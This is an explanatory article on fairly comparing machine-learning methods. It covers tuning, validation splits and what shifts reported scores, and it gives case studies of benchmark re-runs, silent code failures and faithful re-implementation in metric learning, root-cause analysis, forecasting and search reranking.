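# Fair comparison of machine-learning methods: re-implementation, hyperparameter tuning and reproducibility

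## What a comparison of learning methods is meant to show

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples rather than hand-written rules. For instance, a training procedure can produce a program that recognises animals in photographs by taking thousands of photographs that people have labelled and adjusting a large set of numbers until the program's answers mostly match the labels. Many such procedures exist, and researchers keep proposing new ones. They usually argue for a new procedure by running it and older ones on the same data and printing the scores in a table. The comparison is fair when differences in the scores come from the procedures themselves and not from how they were run.

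Suppose a research group has 60,000 photographs of animals in ten categories. An established image classifier labels 94.0% of the test photographs correctly, and the group's new classifier labels 95.0% correctly. The group concludes that the new classifier is better. Whether that follows depends on what "the new classifier" refers to and on much that happened before the group wrote up the results.

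### Methods, models and data

A *method* is a procedure that turns training data into a model. It includes the architecture (in a neural network, the arrangement of layers), the loss that training reduces, and the rest of the training recipe. A *model* is the result, a fixed function from photograph to label. Running one method twice usually gives two slightly different models. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, explained the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and builds it into the instrument, so it wants the best model. A company that sells an email program whose junk filter keeps relearning from the messages each user flags cannot know what models will result, so it has to pick the best method.

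Training sets the numbers inside a model, but somebody has to choose the *hyperparameters* beforehand. Raschka (2018), *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that labels a new item by majority vote among the *k* most similar training items. Both *k* and the measure of similarity are hyperparameters. The best-known hyperparameter of a neural network is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. A *configuration* is one complete set of hyperparameter values, and tuning means trying several configurations and keeping the best.

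Researchers divide their data into three parts instead of two because they need separate data for tuning. Following the *holdout* procedure that Raschka describes, the group might put 45,000 photographs into the training data, 5,000 into the validation data and 10,000 into the test data. It trains one model per configuration on the training data, scores each model on the validation data, and keeps the configuration that did best. It may then retrain on the training and validation photographs together. It scores the final model on the test data once, at the end. If the group used the test score to choose the configuration, the score it reported would tend to be too high, because the configuration would have been chosen for doing well on those same photographs.

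With a single split, a lot hangs on which photographs happened to land in the validation part. *k-fold cross-validation* spreads that risk. Researchers cut the data into *k* equal parts called *folds*, train *k* times, leave out a different fold each time, and average the scores on the left-out folds. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, write it roughly like this, with $S_j$ for fold $j$ and $\hat f^{(j)}$ for the model trained without it:

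$$\hat R^{\mathrm{CV}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\ell\big(\hat f^{(j)}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, the formula gives an average error rate. With five folds, each photograph is used four times for training and once for validation. This takes five training runs per configuration, while the holdout takes one, which is a large part of why deep-learning papers mostly use the holdout. Raschka thinks the holdout is fine if the dataset is large. A cross-validation score used to pick a configuration still tends to be too optimistic, because it is the best of several scores. Nested cross-validation addresses this by repeating the tuning inside every outer split.

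A *benchmark* is a public contest between learning methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its components: a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split, a metric, and a leaderboard. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, made the format standard in the late 1980s, after researchers' early promises of quick solutions to translation and vision had produced little. The rules are deliberately loose, and methods are ranked by their results on the test set. "Anything goes on the training set," writes Hardt (2025) in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. *Baselines* are the existing or simple methods that a new method has to beat.

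The score is an average over particular test items, the *empirical error*. People want to know the *expected error*, the average over all the photographs that might have come from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for treating the empirical error as a measure of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the models (so no model was trained on it), the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

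### Three questions behind one table

If the group's table meets those conditions, it shows which *trained model* is better. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that such scores also support conclusions about which learning algorithms lead to lower error on the problem at hand. Luo and Barber give reasons to be careful about drawing those conclusions.

They define the risk of a fitted model $f$ as its expected loss on a new data point from the distribution $P$, and the risk of a method $\mathcal A$ as the average of that quantity over all the models it might have produced from $n$ training examples:

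$$R_P(f)=\mathbb E\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],\qquad R_{P,n}(\mathcal A)=\mathbb E\big[R_P(\hat f_n)\big]$$

A holdout test estimates the left-hand quantity, but the conclusion "logistic regression performs well on this problem" is a claim about the right-hand one. The same mistake occurs when a paper compares two methods. A researcher who proposes a method implicitly promises that it will outperform the alternatives on other people's data too, so the right-hand quantity is what matters for nearly every results table in the literature.

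The method's risk is also much harder to establish. Luo and Barber prove that a test that can only run a method and examine the output has very little power to establish the method's risk unless the available data is many times larger than the training set. The group has 60,000 photographs, far too few to establish the risk of training on 50,000 this way. Assuming that the method is stable, meaning that small changes in the data barely change the model, helps only when the fitted models hardly vary at all. The theorem is about guarantees that hold for any method and any data, so repeated training runs can still be useful, but a claim about a method always depends on some assumption. Dietterich had already identified a common one. Cross-validation trains on slightly less data than the full set, so its users assume that the methods' relative performance changes slowly with the amount of data.

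The performance of a method with hyperparameters depends on its configuration, so "which method is better" is only meaningful once we specify how each method's configuration is chosen. The tidiest way to do this is to treat the tuning procedure as part of $\mathcal A$. The second question is then which *method* is better when each is properly tuned.

Third, readers usually want to know which idea caused the gain. Say the new classifier has a novel kind of layer, but the group also trained it for longer and distorted the training photographs in a cleverer way. The extra point could come from any of these changes. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that researchers too often propose many tweaks at once without proper ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time to see how much the score drops. Sometimes the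 whole gain comes from one change, or from none of the advertised ones. They cite a study by Melis and colleagues in which a language-model design hardly modified since 1997 beat a series of supposed improvements once all the models were tuned equally carefully. Lipton and Steinhardt do not treat ablation as a complete solution, and they grant that it can require too much computation. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, see the same problem in the field's habit of chasing top scores. They write that it is hard to tell whether the aspect of a model that gets the credit is what raised the score.

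### What goes into a reported score

A simple piece of bookkeeping helps to see how a table can go wrong:

reported score = true performance + implementation + tuning effort + selection + chance

*True performance* here means the method's average accuracy on new photographs, over many training sets and random starts, with correct code and its best configuration. The other terms make the reported accuracy differ from this average. The sum is only a rough model because the terms interact. For example, a bug can change which learning rate works best.

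An error that hits every row equally does little harm. Raschka's illustration has three models with estimated accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%; take ten points off each, and the order stays the same. So the trouble lies in whatever *differs* between rows. With invented numbers, the group's table might have come about like this:

| | Established classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True performance | 95.3 | 95.3 |
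| Implementation | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Tuning effort | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Selection | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Chance | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| **Reported score** | **94.0** | **95.0** |

The two methods are equally good, nobody cheated, and luck even favoured the older one.

*Implementation* differs when the rows come from different code. The group wrote its own classifier and perhaps downloaded the other one, which resizes photographs differently. Papers rarely specify such details. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that every method description leaves out some operations that working code must still perform, because they seem routine. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) measured the consequences. Several people independently implemented one protocol with the random seed fixed, so in principle their results should have been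 identical. The results were identical in 13 of 71 combinations of dataset and model. In the other 58, the fitted quantity varied between implementers, and in ten of those it varied so much that bugs are the more likely explanation. The rest of the spread came from things the protocol had left open, such as how to handle missing values.

*Tuning effort* differs when the group spends three months tuning its own classifier but runs the baseline with the settings from the baseline's original paper. This is probably the most natural kind of unfairness, since people work hardest on what they invented. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) says it is still acceptable practice in relational learning, where methods make predictions from linked database tables, and warns that tuning alone could explain a difference reported in that field.

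*Selection* inflates the winner's score when that score was the reason for choosing it. If the group tries twenty variants of its classifier and prints the best result, part of that result is luck that will not repeat, and a baseline run only once gets no such advantage. *EasyClassifier* (2026) measured the effect in 30 runs on real datasets. The best score from a comparison of several classifiers was 2.5 percentage points too optimistic on average, against 0.7 points for a nested cross-validation score. On random labels, where there is nothing to learn, the best classifier still appeared to reach 55.6%, while the nested score was 48.8%. These datasets were small, with at most 1,261 rows available for the comparison, so the inflation should be smaller for the group with thousands of validation photographs.

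*Chance* accounts for the rest. Dietterich lists its sources as the draw of the test data, the draw of the training data, randomness inside the method, and wrong labels in the test set. For the test draw, Raschka gives the variance of an accuracy measured on $n$ items as $ACC(1-ACC)/n$, so a score of 95% has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on 10,000 photographs and 0.7 points on 1,000. A one-point lead is therefore stronger evidence on the larger set, and statistical tests formalise this judgement. The formula does not include randomness in training, which can be far larger. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) reran text classifiers with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. For transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, the spread was "so great that the results are effectively unknown",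 and the uncertainty far exceeded the average differences between methods.

### Rerunning, re-implementing and testing on new data

Outsiders who doubt the group's table can check it in three ways. They can rerun the group's code on the group's data, which shows whether the code produced the reported numbers. But a rerun keeps every bug and every under-tuned baseline, so the one-point lead will reappear whether or not it means anything. They can also reimplement the method from the paper, which tests whether the result depends on the group's implementation. Pineau and colleagues see significant value in this because released code can contain mistakes. Finally, outsiders can try both classifiers on new photographs. This is the most stringent test of the claim that one method is better, although an under-tuned baseline may well lose there too.

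These checks also differ a great deal in difficulty. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to obtain the central results of 100 recent conference papers. The strongest agent succeeded on 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained weights. Where the agents had to write the code themselves, that agent succeeded on 12%, and no agent exceeded 15%. When models are tested on a new dataset, even a similar one, their accuracy figures do not carry over, but their ranking often does. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, which its makers built to match the ImageNet dataset in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on ImageNot from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet.

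People use the word "reproducible" for all three checks, and for other things too. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorted 101 papers on the subject into eight topics. Only 16.8% of the papers were mainly about other people rerunning the original code and data, and 15.8% were about obtaining the results with different code or data. The largest group, 19.8%, dealt with how to decide which of two models is better. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, has also swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so a "replicated" badge from 2019 means what a "reproduced" badge means now.

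| What others do | ACM, since 2020 | Pineau and colleagues | Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code on the same data | reproduced | reproducible | reproducibility |
| Write new code, same data | replicated | robust | replicability |
| Run the authors' code on new data | no separate term | replicable | adaptability |
| Write new code, new data | replicated | generalisable | replicability |

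Recent papers still disagree on what "reproducible" and "replicable" mean. *RecourseBench* (2026) uses "replicable" for running the original code on new data, as Pineau and colleagues do. *ReproBridge* (2026) requires a reproduction to use the authors' released materials, whereas *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) treats re-implementation from the paper as one type of reproducibility. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) calls such re-implementation "direct replicability". The meaning can change even within one paper. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) adopt the ACM's definition, which requires the authors' code, but a paragraph later they use "reproducibility" for an earlier project by Raff, who tried to re-implement 255 papers without looking at their code and succeeded with 63.5%.

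From here on, a *reproduction* is any attempt by others to obtain a paper's results. A *rerun* is a reproduction that uses the paper's code, and a *re-implementation* is one that uses new code. A result is *reproducible* if reproductions succeed. Trying a method on data that the paper did not use is a *test on new data*, which the term "reproducible" does not cover.

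## Why re-running methods in one codebase changes their ranking

Researchers can address unequal implementations with a *common framework*, one codebase in which all the compared methods share data handling, training code and evaluation. *UniRank* (2026), a benchmark for ranking models used in recommender systems, says such a framework has to unify the data pipeline, the task and metric definitions, the model source code, the hyperparameters, the training pipeline and the efficiency optimisations. When researchers re-run published methods in a common framework, the order of the methods often changes and the differences between them sometimes nearly vanish, mostly for mundane reasons.

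### Details that can move a score

Many of the best-documented cases come from *metric learning*, which trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that images of the same class get similar embeddings. An image search system can then embed a user's picture and return the stored pictures with the nearest embeddings. The usual score, called Recall@1 or Precision@1, is the percentage of pictures whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

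Metric-learning researchers rarely train a network from scratch. They usually start from a *pretrained backbone*, a network already trained to classify photographs in the large ImageNet dataset, and continue training it on their own data. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) scored three backbones before any metric learning. On CUB200, a dataset of bird photographs, GoogleNet reached 41.1% Recall@1, ResNet50 48.7% and BN-Inception 51.1%. A method that uses ResNet50 therefore starts more than seven points ahead of rivals on GoogleNet, and one widely cited 2017 paper claimed huge gains from such a comparison. Using the same backbone for every method removes this advantage, but that backbone may suit some methods better than others. *CouCE* (2026) compares all its methods on ResNet50. One of them, DCML, had published results only on BN-Inception, and its scores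 were consistently lower when *CouCE* adapted the official code to ResNet50. DCML may depend on the older backbone, or the adaptation may have gone wrong.

*Input size* matters because a bigger image or a longer history holds more information. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) compares methods for telling individual jaguars apart, giving one family of models 440-pixel images and another 320-pixel ones. *TimeBraid* (2026) has a results table in which the new forecasting model reads 2,880 past time steps while the baselines keep their official input lengths, so a reader cannot tell how much of any lead comes from the extra history. Giving every model the same input length can also be unfair. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 paper that gave every model 96 past steps for fairness, although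 the developers of DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, had already warned that it underfits with fewer than 336. When Brigato and colleagues tuned DLinear, including its input length, its error on a weather dataset fell by 15%.

Differences in *preprocessing and augmentation* are harder to spot because the paper and the code may not match. Most metric-learning papers describe resizing each training image to 256×256 pixels, cropping out a random 227×227 square, and mirroring it half of the time. Musgrave and colleagues found that the official code of some recent papers uses a crop that also varies in size and shape, which gives the network more varied training data and helps prevent overfitting. A baseline trained from the published description lacks this benefit.

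*Output dimension* has a similar effect. A longer embedding can hold more distinctions, and accuracy rises with length. In the tables of Musgrave and colleagues, one old method scores 59.7% on the bird photographs with 128 numbers per image and 68.1% with 512. Length doesn't account for the whole gain, because the 512 numbers are the combined outputs of four separately trained models. Still, the 8.4-point gain is larger than the 5.4-point gap between the best and worst of the 14 methods they compared at 128 numbers.

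The *optimiser* is the rule that adjusts the model's parameters in response to its errors, and the *schedule* changes the size of those adjustments over time. Metric-learning papers have used several optimisers. Adam and RMSprop converge faster, while plain stochastic gradient descent may generalise better, so the effect of this choice on the final score is hard to predict. The effect also depends on the *stopping rule*. Training all methods for the same small number of steps favours those that converge quickly, while training until the validation score levels off gives slower methods time to reach their best results. Minor training settings can matter just as much. The code of one 2019 paper freezes the parameters of the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through it. According to a comment in the code, this raises the score on CUB200 by two points, but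 the paper does not mention it.

Training also produces a series of snapshots, or *checkpoints*, and researchers have to choose one. A method whose score fluctuates gains more from taking the best of many checkpoints than a steady method does. The jaguar study picks the representative checkpoint of one family by lowest validation loss and that of another by highest validation retrieval score, and it lists these rules in a table. The metric used to choose also matters. Musgrave and colleagues found that Recall@1 fluctuates more from one check to the next than a metric that takes more of the neighbours into account, which makes it a worse guide to the best checkpoint.

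Even the code that computes the metric can differ. Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?*, compared a hand-written routine for nDCG@10, a standard score for the top ten search results, with the usual library. On one dataset the two differed by about 2.5 points, as much as several of the gains reported in that line of work. If the same routine scores every method, most of the shift should cancel. The difference distorts the comparison when a group scores its own method with one routine and takes the baseline's number from a paper that used another.

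A method's rank can also depend on whether the evaluator counts crashes as wrong answers or leaves them out. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, audited benchmarks for root-cause analysis, in which a method reads the monitoring data of a failed online service and ranks the components that may have caused the failure. One method, TraceRCA, crashed on 17 of 90 failures. If the crashes count as wrong answers, it ranks the true cause first in 53.3% of cases, just behind another method, CIRCA, at 54.4%. If the evaluator leaves them out, TraceRCA rises to 66%, well ahead of CIRCA. The benchmark's own paper reports 0.66, even though it defines the metric as dividing by all cases. This was the only such reversal among 71 comparisons between published methods on that data.

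### Metric learning in one framework

Musgrave and colleagues removed nearly all of these differences. They trained every method from the same BN-Inception backbone with frozen batch normalisation, a 128-dimensional embedding, batches of 32 images, the more sophisticated crop, and RMSprop at a learning rate of one millionth. They varied only the loss function, comparing 13 losses from 2006 to 2019, plus one loss combined with a scheme for picking instructive training pairs.

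Each loss has its own hyperparameters, which they tuned with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to choose the next configuration. Each round was a four-fold cross-validation on the first half of the classes. The folds contained different classes because the task is to recognise classes the network has never seen. They used the second half only for testing. They then repeated the training ten times with the best configuration and reported the average with a confidence interval. Most earlier papers had no validation data and made their choices by looking at test scores.

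According to the original papers, progress had been spectacular. Many reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, and of nearly 50% over the similarly old triplet loss. In the common framework, Precision@1 with the 512-number embeddings came out like this:

| Dataset | Contrastive loss | Triplet loss | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
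| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

On the bird dataset, the contrastive loss outperformed every method published in the following 13 years. On the other two datasets, the best newer method outperformed the contrastive loss by a relative 4 to 5%.

Much of the original gap came from faulty baselines. Musgrave and colleagues trace some of the low numbers to a 2016 paper whose implementation of the contrastive loss used only N/2 pairs from a batch of N images. For a batch of 32 images, that is 16 of the 496 possible pairs. The same paper set the margin for the triplet loss to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. The margin is how much further an image should be from one of a different class than from one of its own class. Later papers mostly cited the low scores instead of running the old losses themselves.

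The paper's abstract calls the gains "marginal at best", which is slightly harsh. On cars and products, the newer losses lead by several times the width of the confidence intervals, so they did bring some improvement. The fixed settings also affected the ranking. A loss called FastAP came out near the bottom with batches of 32 images but matched the rest with batches of 256. A method that needs a different batch size or learning rate from the one the common framework uses will look worse than it is. Neither point is enough to justify a claimed improvement of 100%.

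### A wrong table and a duplicated header

Hu and colleagues audited root-cause analysis by running the released implementations of 16 methods rather than writing new code. They used 11 applications and traffic scenarios from three public benchmarks, and examined the setup surrounding the methods.

One of the benchmarks, RCAEval, contains 125 failures for each of three web applications. For two of these, Sock Shop and Train Ticket, every failure comes with two tables of monitoring data. The raw export has more than 400 columns for Sock Shop and more than 1,100 for Train Ticket. The reduced table keeps a few aggregate measurements per service and has about 60 columns for Sock Shop and 200 for Train Ticket. The documentation matches the reduced table, but the released runner, which loads the data and executes the methods, reads the raw export. The lines that would switch it to the reduced table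 are commented out.

This choice reverses the ranking of two published methods. The table gives the share of failures for which each method ranked the true cause first.

| | Sock Shop, reduced | Sock Shop, raw | Train Ticket, reduced | Train Ticket, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO | 0.848 | 0.200 | 0.560 | 0.120 |
| CIRCA | 0.704 | 0.200 | 0.328 | 0.000 |
| RCD | 0.389 | 0.296 | 0.088 | 0.091 |

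CIRCA beats RCD by a wide margin on both applications with the reduced tables, but RCD beats CIRCA on both with the raw exports. All four confidence intervals exclude zero, so a significance test would not have revealed the problem, and collecting more failures would only have made both contradictory conclusions look more certain. Some of the other methods did better with the raw export on Train Ticket, so it doesn't simply make the task harder for every method.

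Hu and colleagues decided that the reduced table is the right one, partly because of the documentation and partly because BARO comes close to its published scores only with that table. BARO's developers also built RCAEval, so they presumably knew which file to use. This is decent evidence but not proof, because the benchmark's paper does not specify the file. Hu and colleagues admit that their own first runs also read the raw exports, and that they noticed only because BARO's numbers were off.

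The third application, Online Boutique, had a different fault. In 50 of its 125 tables, one column header appears twice. CIRCA fails on these tables without reporting an error. In 49 of them it returned the columns in file order, and the scoring script graded this as a real ranking. On the files as released, CIRCA scored 0.432, and another method, CausalRCA, beat it by 18.4 points, with a confidence interval far from zero. When Hu and colleagues deleted the duplicate column and ran CIRCA again, its score rose to 0.672. CausalRCA then trailed by 5.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. The repeated header had caused the only well-supported reversal between published methods in that release of the benchmark.

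CausalRCA also failed silently. It calls a function that newer versions of a software library no longer contain, catches the resulting error, and returns the input columns in their existing order as its ranking. This happened in all 30 test cases with the newer library and in none with the older one. Anyone who installed the benchmark with up-to-date software would have scored the column order instead of the method's output. A quick way to check for both failures is to compare a method's ranking with the order of its input columns.

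One solid result with the reduced tables and repaired files was that BARO beat each of the other four published methods on all three applications, by average margins between 14.7 and 65.6 points.

### Forecasting, medical images and search

Long-term forecasting methods predict the next 96 to 720 values of a series such as electricity use or temperature. Brigato and colleagues collected the share of comparisons that each model won in its own paper, by squared error: 50% for DLinear in 2022, 87.5% for PatchTST in 2023, 81% or 94% for TimeMixer in 2024 (depending on how its developers tuned the models), and 85.7% for TimeXer later that year. These figures are compatible because each paper compares its model with earlier ones. Together they suggest that the field keeps making large advances.

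Brigato and colleagues then ran these four models and a fifth, iTransformer, on 14 datasets. They gave each model 40 trials in the hyperparameter search and trained its best configuration with three seeds. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3. Ranked by squared error, the models averaged between 2.93 and 3.21, with the plain linear model last by a small margin. iTransformer had the lowest average error, 0.57 against 0.71 for the runner-up, but only because of one dataset of brain recordings. Without that dataset, iTransformer and three of the other models have average errors between 0.48 and 0.51.

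On the three groups of datasets that the original papers share, the re-run models scored about as well as the published results or better. This is evidence against the objection that poor re-implementations dragged the good models down to the level of the bad ones. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, extended the experiment to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks and still found that slight changes in the set-up change the results drastically.

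Medical imaging has a similar history. Researchers have published thousands of variants of U-Net, a network that outlines structures such as organs in scans. *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) reports that many claims of beating U-Net on 3D images fail when tested with adequate baselines and sufficient datasets. *U-Bench* (2025) evaluated 100 variants in the same way on 28 datasets, and only a minority were significantly better than the original.

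Sometimes the published ranking survives. Ghosh and Chatterjee re-implemented a method by Long and colleagues for reordering search results. A cheap search first collects candidate passages, and a language model then scores them. In the baseline, the model answers whether a passage is relevant to the query, and the score compares the probabilities $p$ that it gives to "yes" and to "no":

$$\text{score}=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

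The new method adds a contrastive score, for which the model compares each passage with a shared reference passage, and averages the two.

Working only from the paper's text, Ghosh and Chatterjee got 0.24 for the baseline, where the paper reports 0.66. The paper's released code revealed eight choices that the text leaves out. Capitalization had the largest effect. The new code looked up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", but the model put nearly all of its probability on "yes" and "no". Switching to the lower-case words alone raised the score from 0.24 to 0.55. The contrastive score does not depend on these words, so a team that missed this mistake would have seen it far outscore a wrongly computed baseline. Another omitted choice was the text that begins the model's answer. If it is empty, the probabilities are almost uniform and both scores become useless, yet the program still runs to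 the end and prints plausible numbers.

Once all eight choices matched, the new method's scores were within 1.6% of the published ones on average across six settings on the main benchmark. The method also beat the baseline in all 22 settings that Ghosh and Chatterjee tried, including some with a stronger first search than the original paper had used. The lead was statistically significant in 12 of them after correcting for the number of tests. The results gave less support to the paper's explanation of why the method works. Averaging beat the contrastive score alone in only 5 of the 22 settings and was significantly worse in one, and a much simpler way of building the reference passage worked just as well. Ghosh and Chatterjee tested a two-part version of the method, not the strongest variant in the paper, so the more elaborate variants may still bring some benefit.

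### Finding the detail responsible

A new framework usually changes many things at once, which makes it hard to learn why a ranking changed. Musgrave and colleagues changed the backbone, cropping, optimiser, tuning and use of test data together. They attribute much of the narrowing of the gaps between methods to careful tuning, but their main results do not show how much of the previously reported gains came from tuning, how much from bad baseline code and how much from unequal backbones.

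The RCAEval benchmark shows the difficulty more clearly. It has a second collection of failures from the same three applications. BARO dominated the first collection, but its score on Sock Shop fell from 0.848 there to 0.067 in the second. The second collection has new failures, an additional type of fault and more kinds of measurement, and it samples the data differently. Hu and colleagues could rule out the additional fault type as the reason for the changed rankings, because just as many comparisons kept their sign without it. They have good reason to suspect the new measurements, because in 81 of the 90 cases BARO ranked the database's disk activity first, whatever the real fault was, and the first collection does not record disk activity. But they concede that they cannot separate the effects of the differences between the two collections using the released data. Running BARO without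 the disk columns would at least test their suspicion.

The duplicated header is a much cleaner case. Hu and colleagues changed one thing, kept the methods and the failures the same, and watched the reversal disappear. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, applied the same logic to forecasting models. One of the details they isolated is whether a model shares all its parameters among the series it predicts or keeps a few separate ones for each. TimeMixer keeps some separate parameters in a normalisation step, which Moretti and colleagues discovered by reading its code, and iTransformer does not. They added such parameters to iTransformer and removed them from TimeMixer. These are the squared errors on the electricity use of 321 customers, where lower is better:

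| | With separate parameters | Without |
|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 0.151 | 0.180 |
| iTransformer | 0.139 | 0.154 |

When a benchmark runs each model as its developers released it, the scores are 0.151 and 0.154, with TimeMixer narrowly ahead of iTransformer. Within either column, iTransformer wins clearly. TimeMixer's lead therefore came from the parameters rather than the architecture that its paper is about.

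Moretti and colleagues also compared the models with the same calendar information, such as the time of day, which iTransformer's original code feeds to the model and PatchTST's does not. On solar-power data, iTransformer has an error of 0.197 with the calendar and PatchTST has 0.225 without it, but PatchTST's error falls to 0.196 when it gets the calendar too. They then tested iTransformer's distinctive part, an attention layer that shares information between the series, by replacing it with a plain layer that handles each series separately. The errors on four datasets stayed the same or fell, except on electricity, where the error rose by 0.001.

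Changing one detail at a time has its own limits, because details interact. Separate parameters help iTransformer on the electricity data but hurt it on road traffic. In the search example, several of the eight omissions were each enough to wreck the ranking, so a researcher who corrected one while another remained might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the corrected omission didn't matter. Testing every combination would avoid this mistake, but eight choices with two options each require 2⁸ = 256 runs per method, compared with nine for testing the original set-up and then each change separately. Even nine runs may be too many for large networks.

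Some would also question whether the effort is worthwhile, since ImageNet and the M forecasting competitions drove a great deal of progress by scoring whole systems rather than their components. Moretti and colleagues grant that this view has merit, especially where the parts are hard to separate. They answer that a contest can show which system won and still leave the next designer copying the wrong part of it, and the attention layer in iTransformer seems to be such a part, at least on those four datasets.

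## How to check that a re-implementation is faithful

When a method does badly in a common framework, its developers can object that the version tested was not faithful to theirs. The re-implementation may contain a mistake, or the shared settings may have removed part of the training recipe that the method depends on. This objection is often reasonable. For example, DCML scored low after *CouCE* moved it to a new backbone, and FastAP ranked near the bottom in metric learning until it got larger batches.

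The framework's builders can reply by showing, before they change any setting, that their version reaches the original score in the original setting. This reply only goes so far. A method that passes there may still suffer under the shared settings, two mistakes can cancel out, and sometimes the original code doesn't reach the published score either. A careful check therefore goes in steps:

1. Run the original code on the original data with several seeds, and compare the average with the published score.
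2. Port the method to the new framework, keeping every original setting.
3. Give both versions the same inputs and weights, and compare what each component outputs.
4. Train the port with several seeds, and check that its scores differ from those of the original code by no more than chance would explain.
5. Change the settings to the shared ones, one at a time, and record the score after each change.

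This check would have settled the question about DCML. If the adapted code had matched the published score with BN-Inception and scored lower only with ResNet50, the change of backbone would have explained the drop.

If the original code does not reproduce its published score, there is nothing to compare a re-implementation with. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a published method by running its released code unmodified. Accuracy came close to the reported figure under one of the method's protocols but not under another, because the language model often answered in the wrong format or flagged nothing. The paper sensibly draws no conclusion about the method from the results under that second protocol.

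### Rerun, port, then new data

Werner, Layaïda and colleagues (2024), in *Reproduce, Replicate, Reevaluate*, followed most of this procedure. They wanted to extend KENN, a method its developers had written with the TensorFlow library, and needed a PyTorch version. They first reran KENN (which they call reproducing), then re-implemented it (replicating) and finally tested it on new data (re-evaluating). This order shows at which stage a problem first appears.

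KENN adds logical rules to an ordinary neural network. The task was to sort scientific papers into six research areas, and under the rules, papers that cite each other belong to the same area. KENN's developers claimed that it beats the plain network, and that the improvement is larger with less training data. They trained KENN 100 times at each of five training-set sizes.

To rerun the original experiments, Werner and colleagues had to write to the developers for the code, and the list of required software had no version numbers. Once the code ran, the average accuracies were within 0.004 of the published ones at every size. They could not test the agreement statistically because the original paper reported only averages, not individual runs. The rerun gave them individual scores to compare with the port's, which is a good reason to rerun code even if you trust the published number.

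For the port, they needed 18 settings, of which the paper stated six. They found others in the code and in TensorFlow's documentation. To find the rest, they replaced random numbers with fixed values and compared the output of each component. This exposed a difference in the libraries' defaults. TensorFlow starts the biases of a linear layer at zero and draws its weights from the Glorot uniform distribution, while PyTorch draws both weights and biases from a different uniform distribution. Comparing the two programs line by line would not reveal this difference, because settings left at their defaults don't appear in the code.

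These are KENN's average accuracies on the original dataset, and its gains over the plain network:

| Data used for training | Accuracy, original code | Accuracy, port | Gain, original code | Gain, port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.651 | 0.629 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| 25% | 0.702 | 0.676 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
| 50% | 0.745 | 0.741 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| 75% | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| 90% | 0.807 | 0.806 | 0.049 | 0.058 |

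Werner and colleagues compared the two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions. At their threshold of 0.01 they found a significant difference only for the smallest training set, and they judged the port reasonably similar. The numbers justify more doubt than that. With 25% of the data, the port's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.088, against 0.012 for the original code. If each version ran 100 times, the standard error of the difference is

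$$\sqrt{\frac{0.012^2}{100}+\frac{0.088^2}{100}}\approx 0.009$$

and the gap of 0.026 is almost three times as large. The wide spread also suggests that some of the port's training runs went badly wrong, which an average can hide.

The port also failed to reproduce one of the two conclusions. KENN still beat the plain network at every training-set size, but its gain no longer grew steadily as the training data shrank. Werner and colleagues point out that the original paper gave no procedure for testing this claim. But the pattern is clear in the original code's results, so the port is the more likely cause of the discrepancy.

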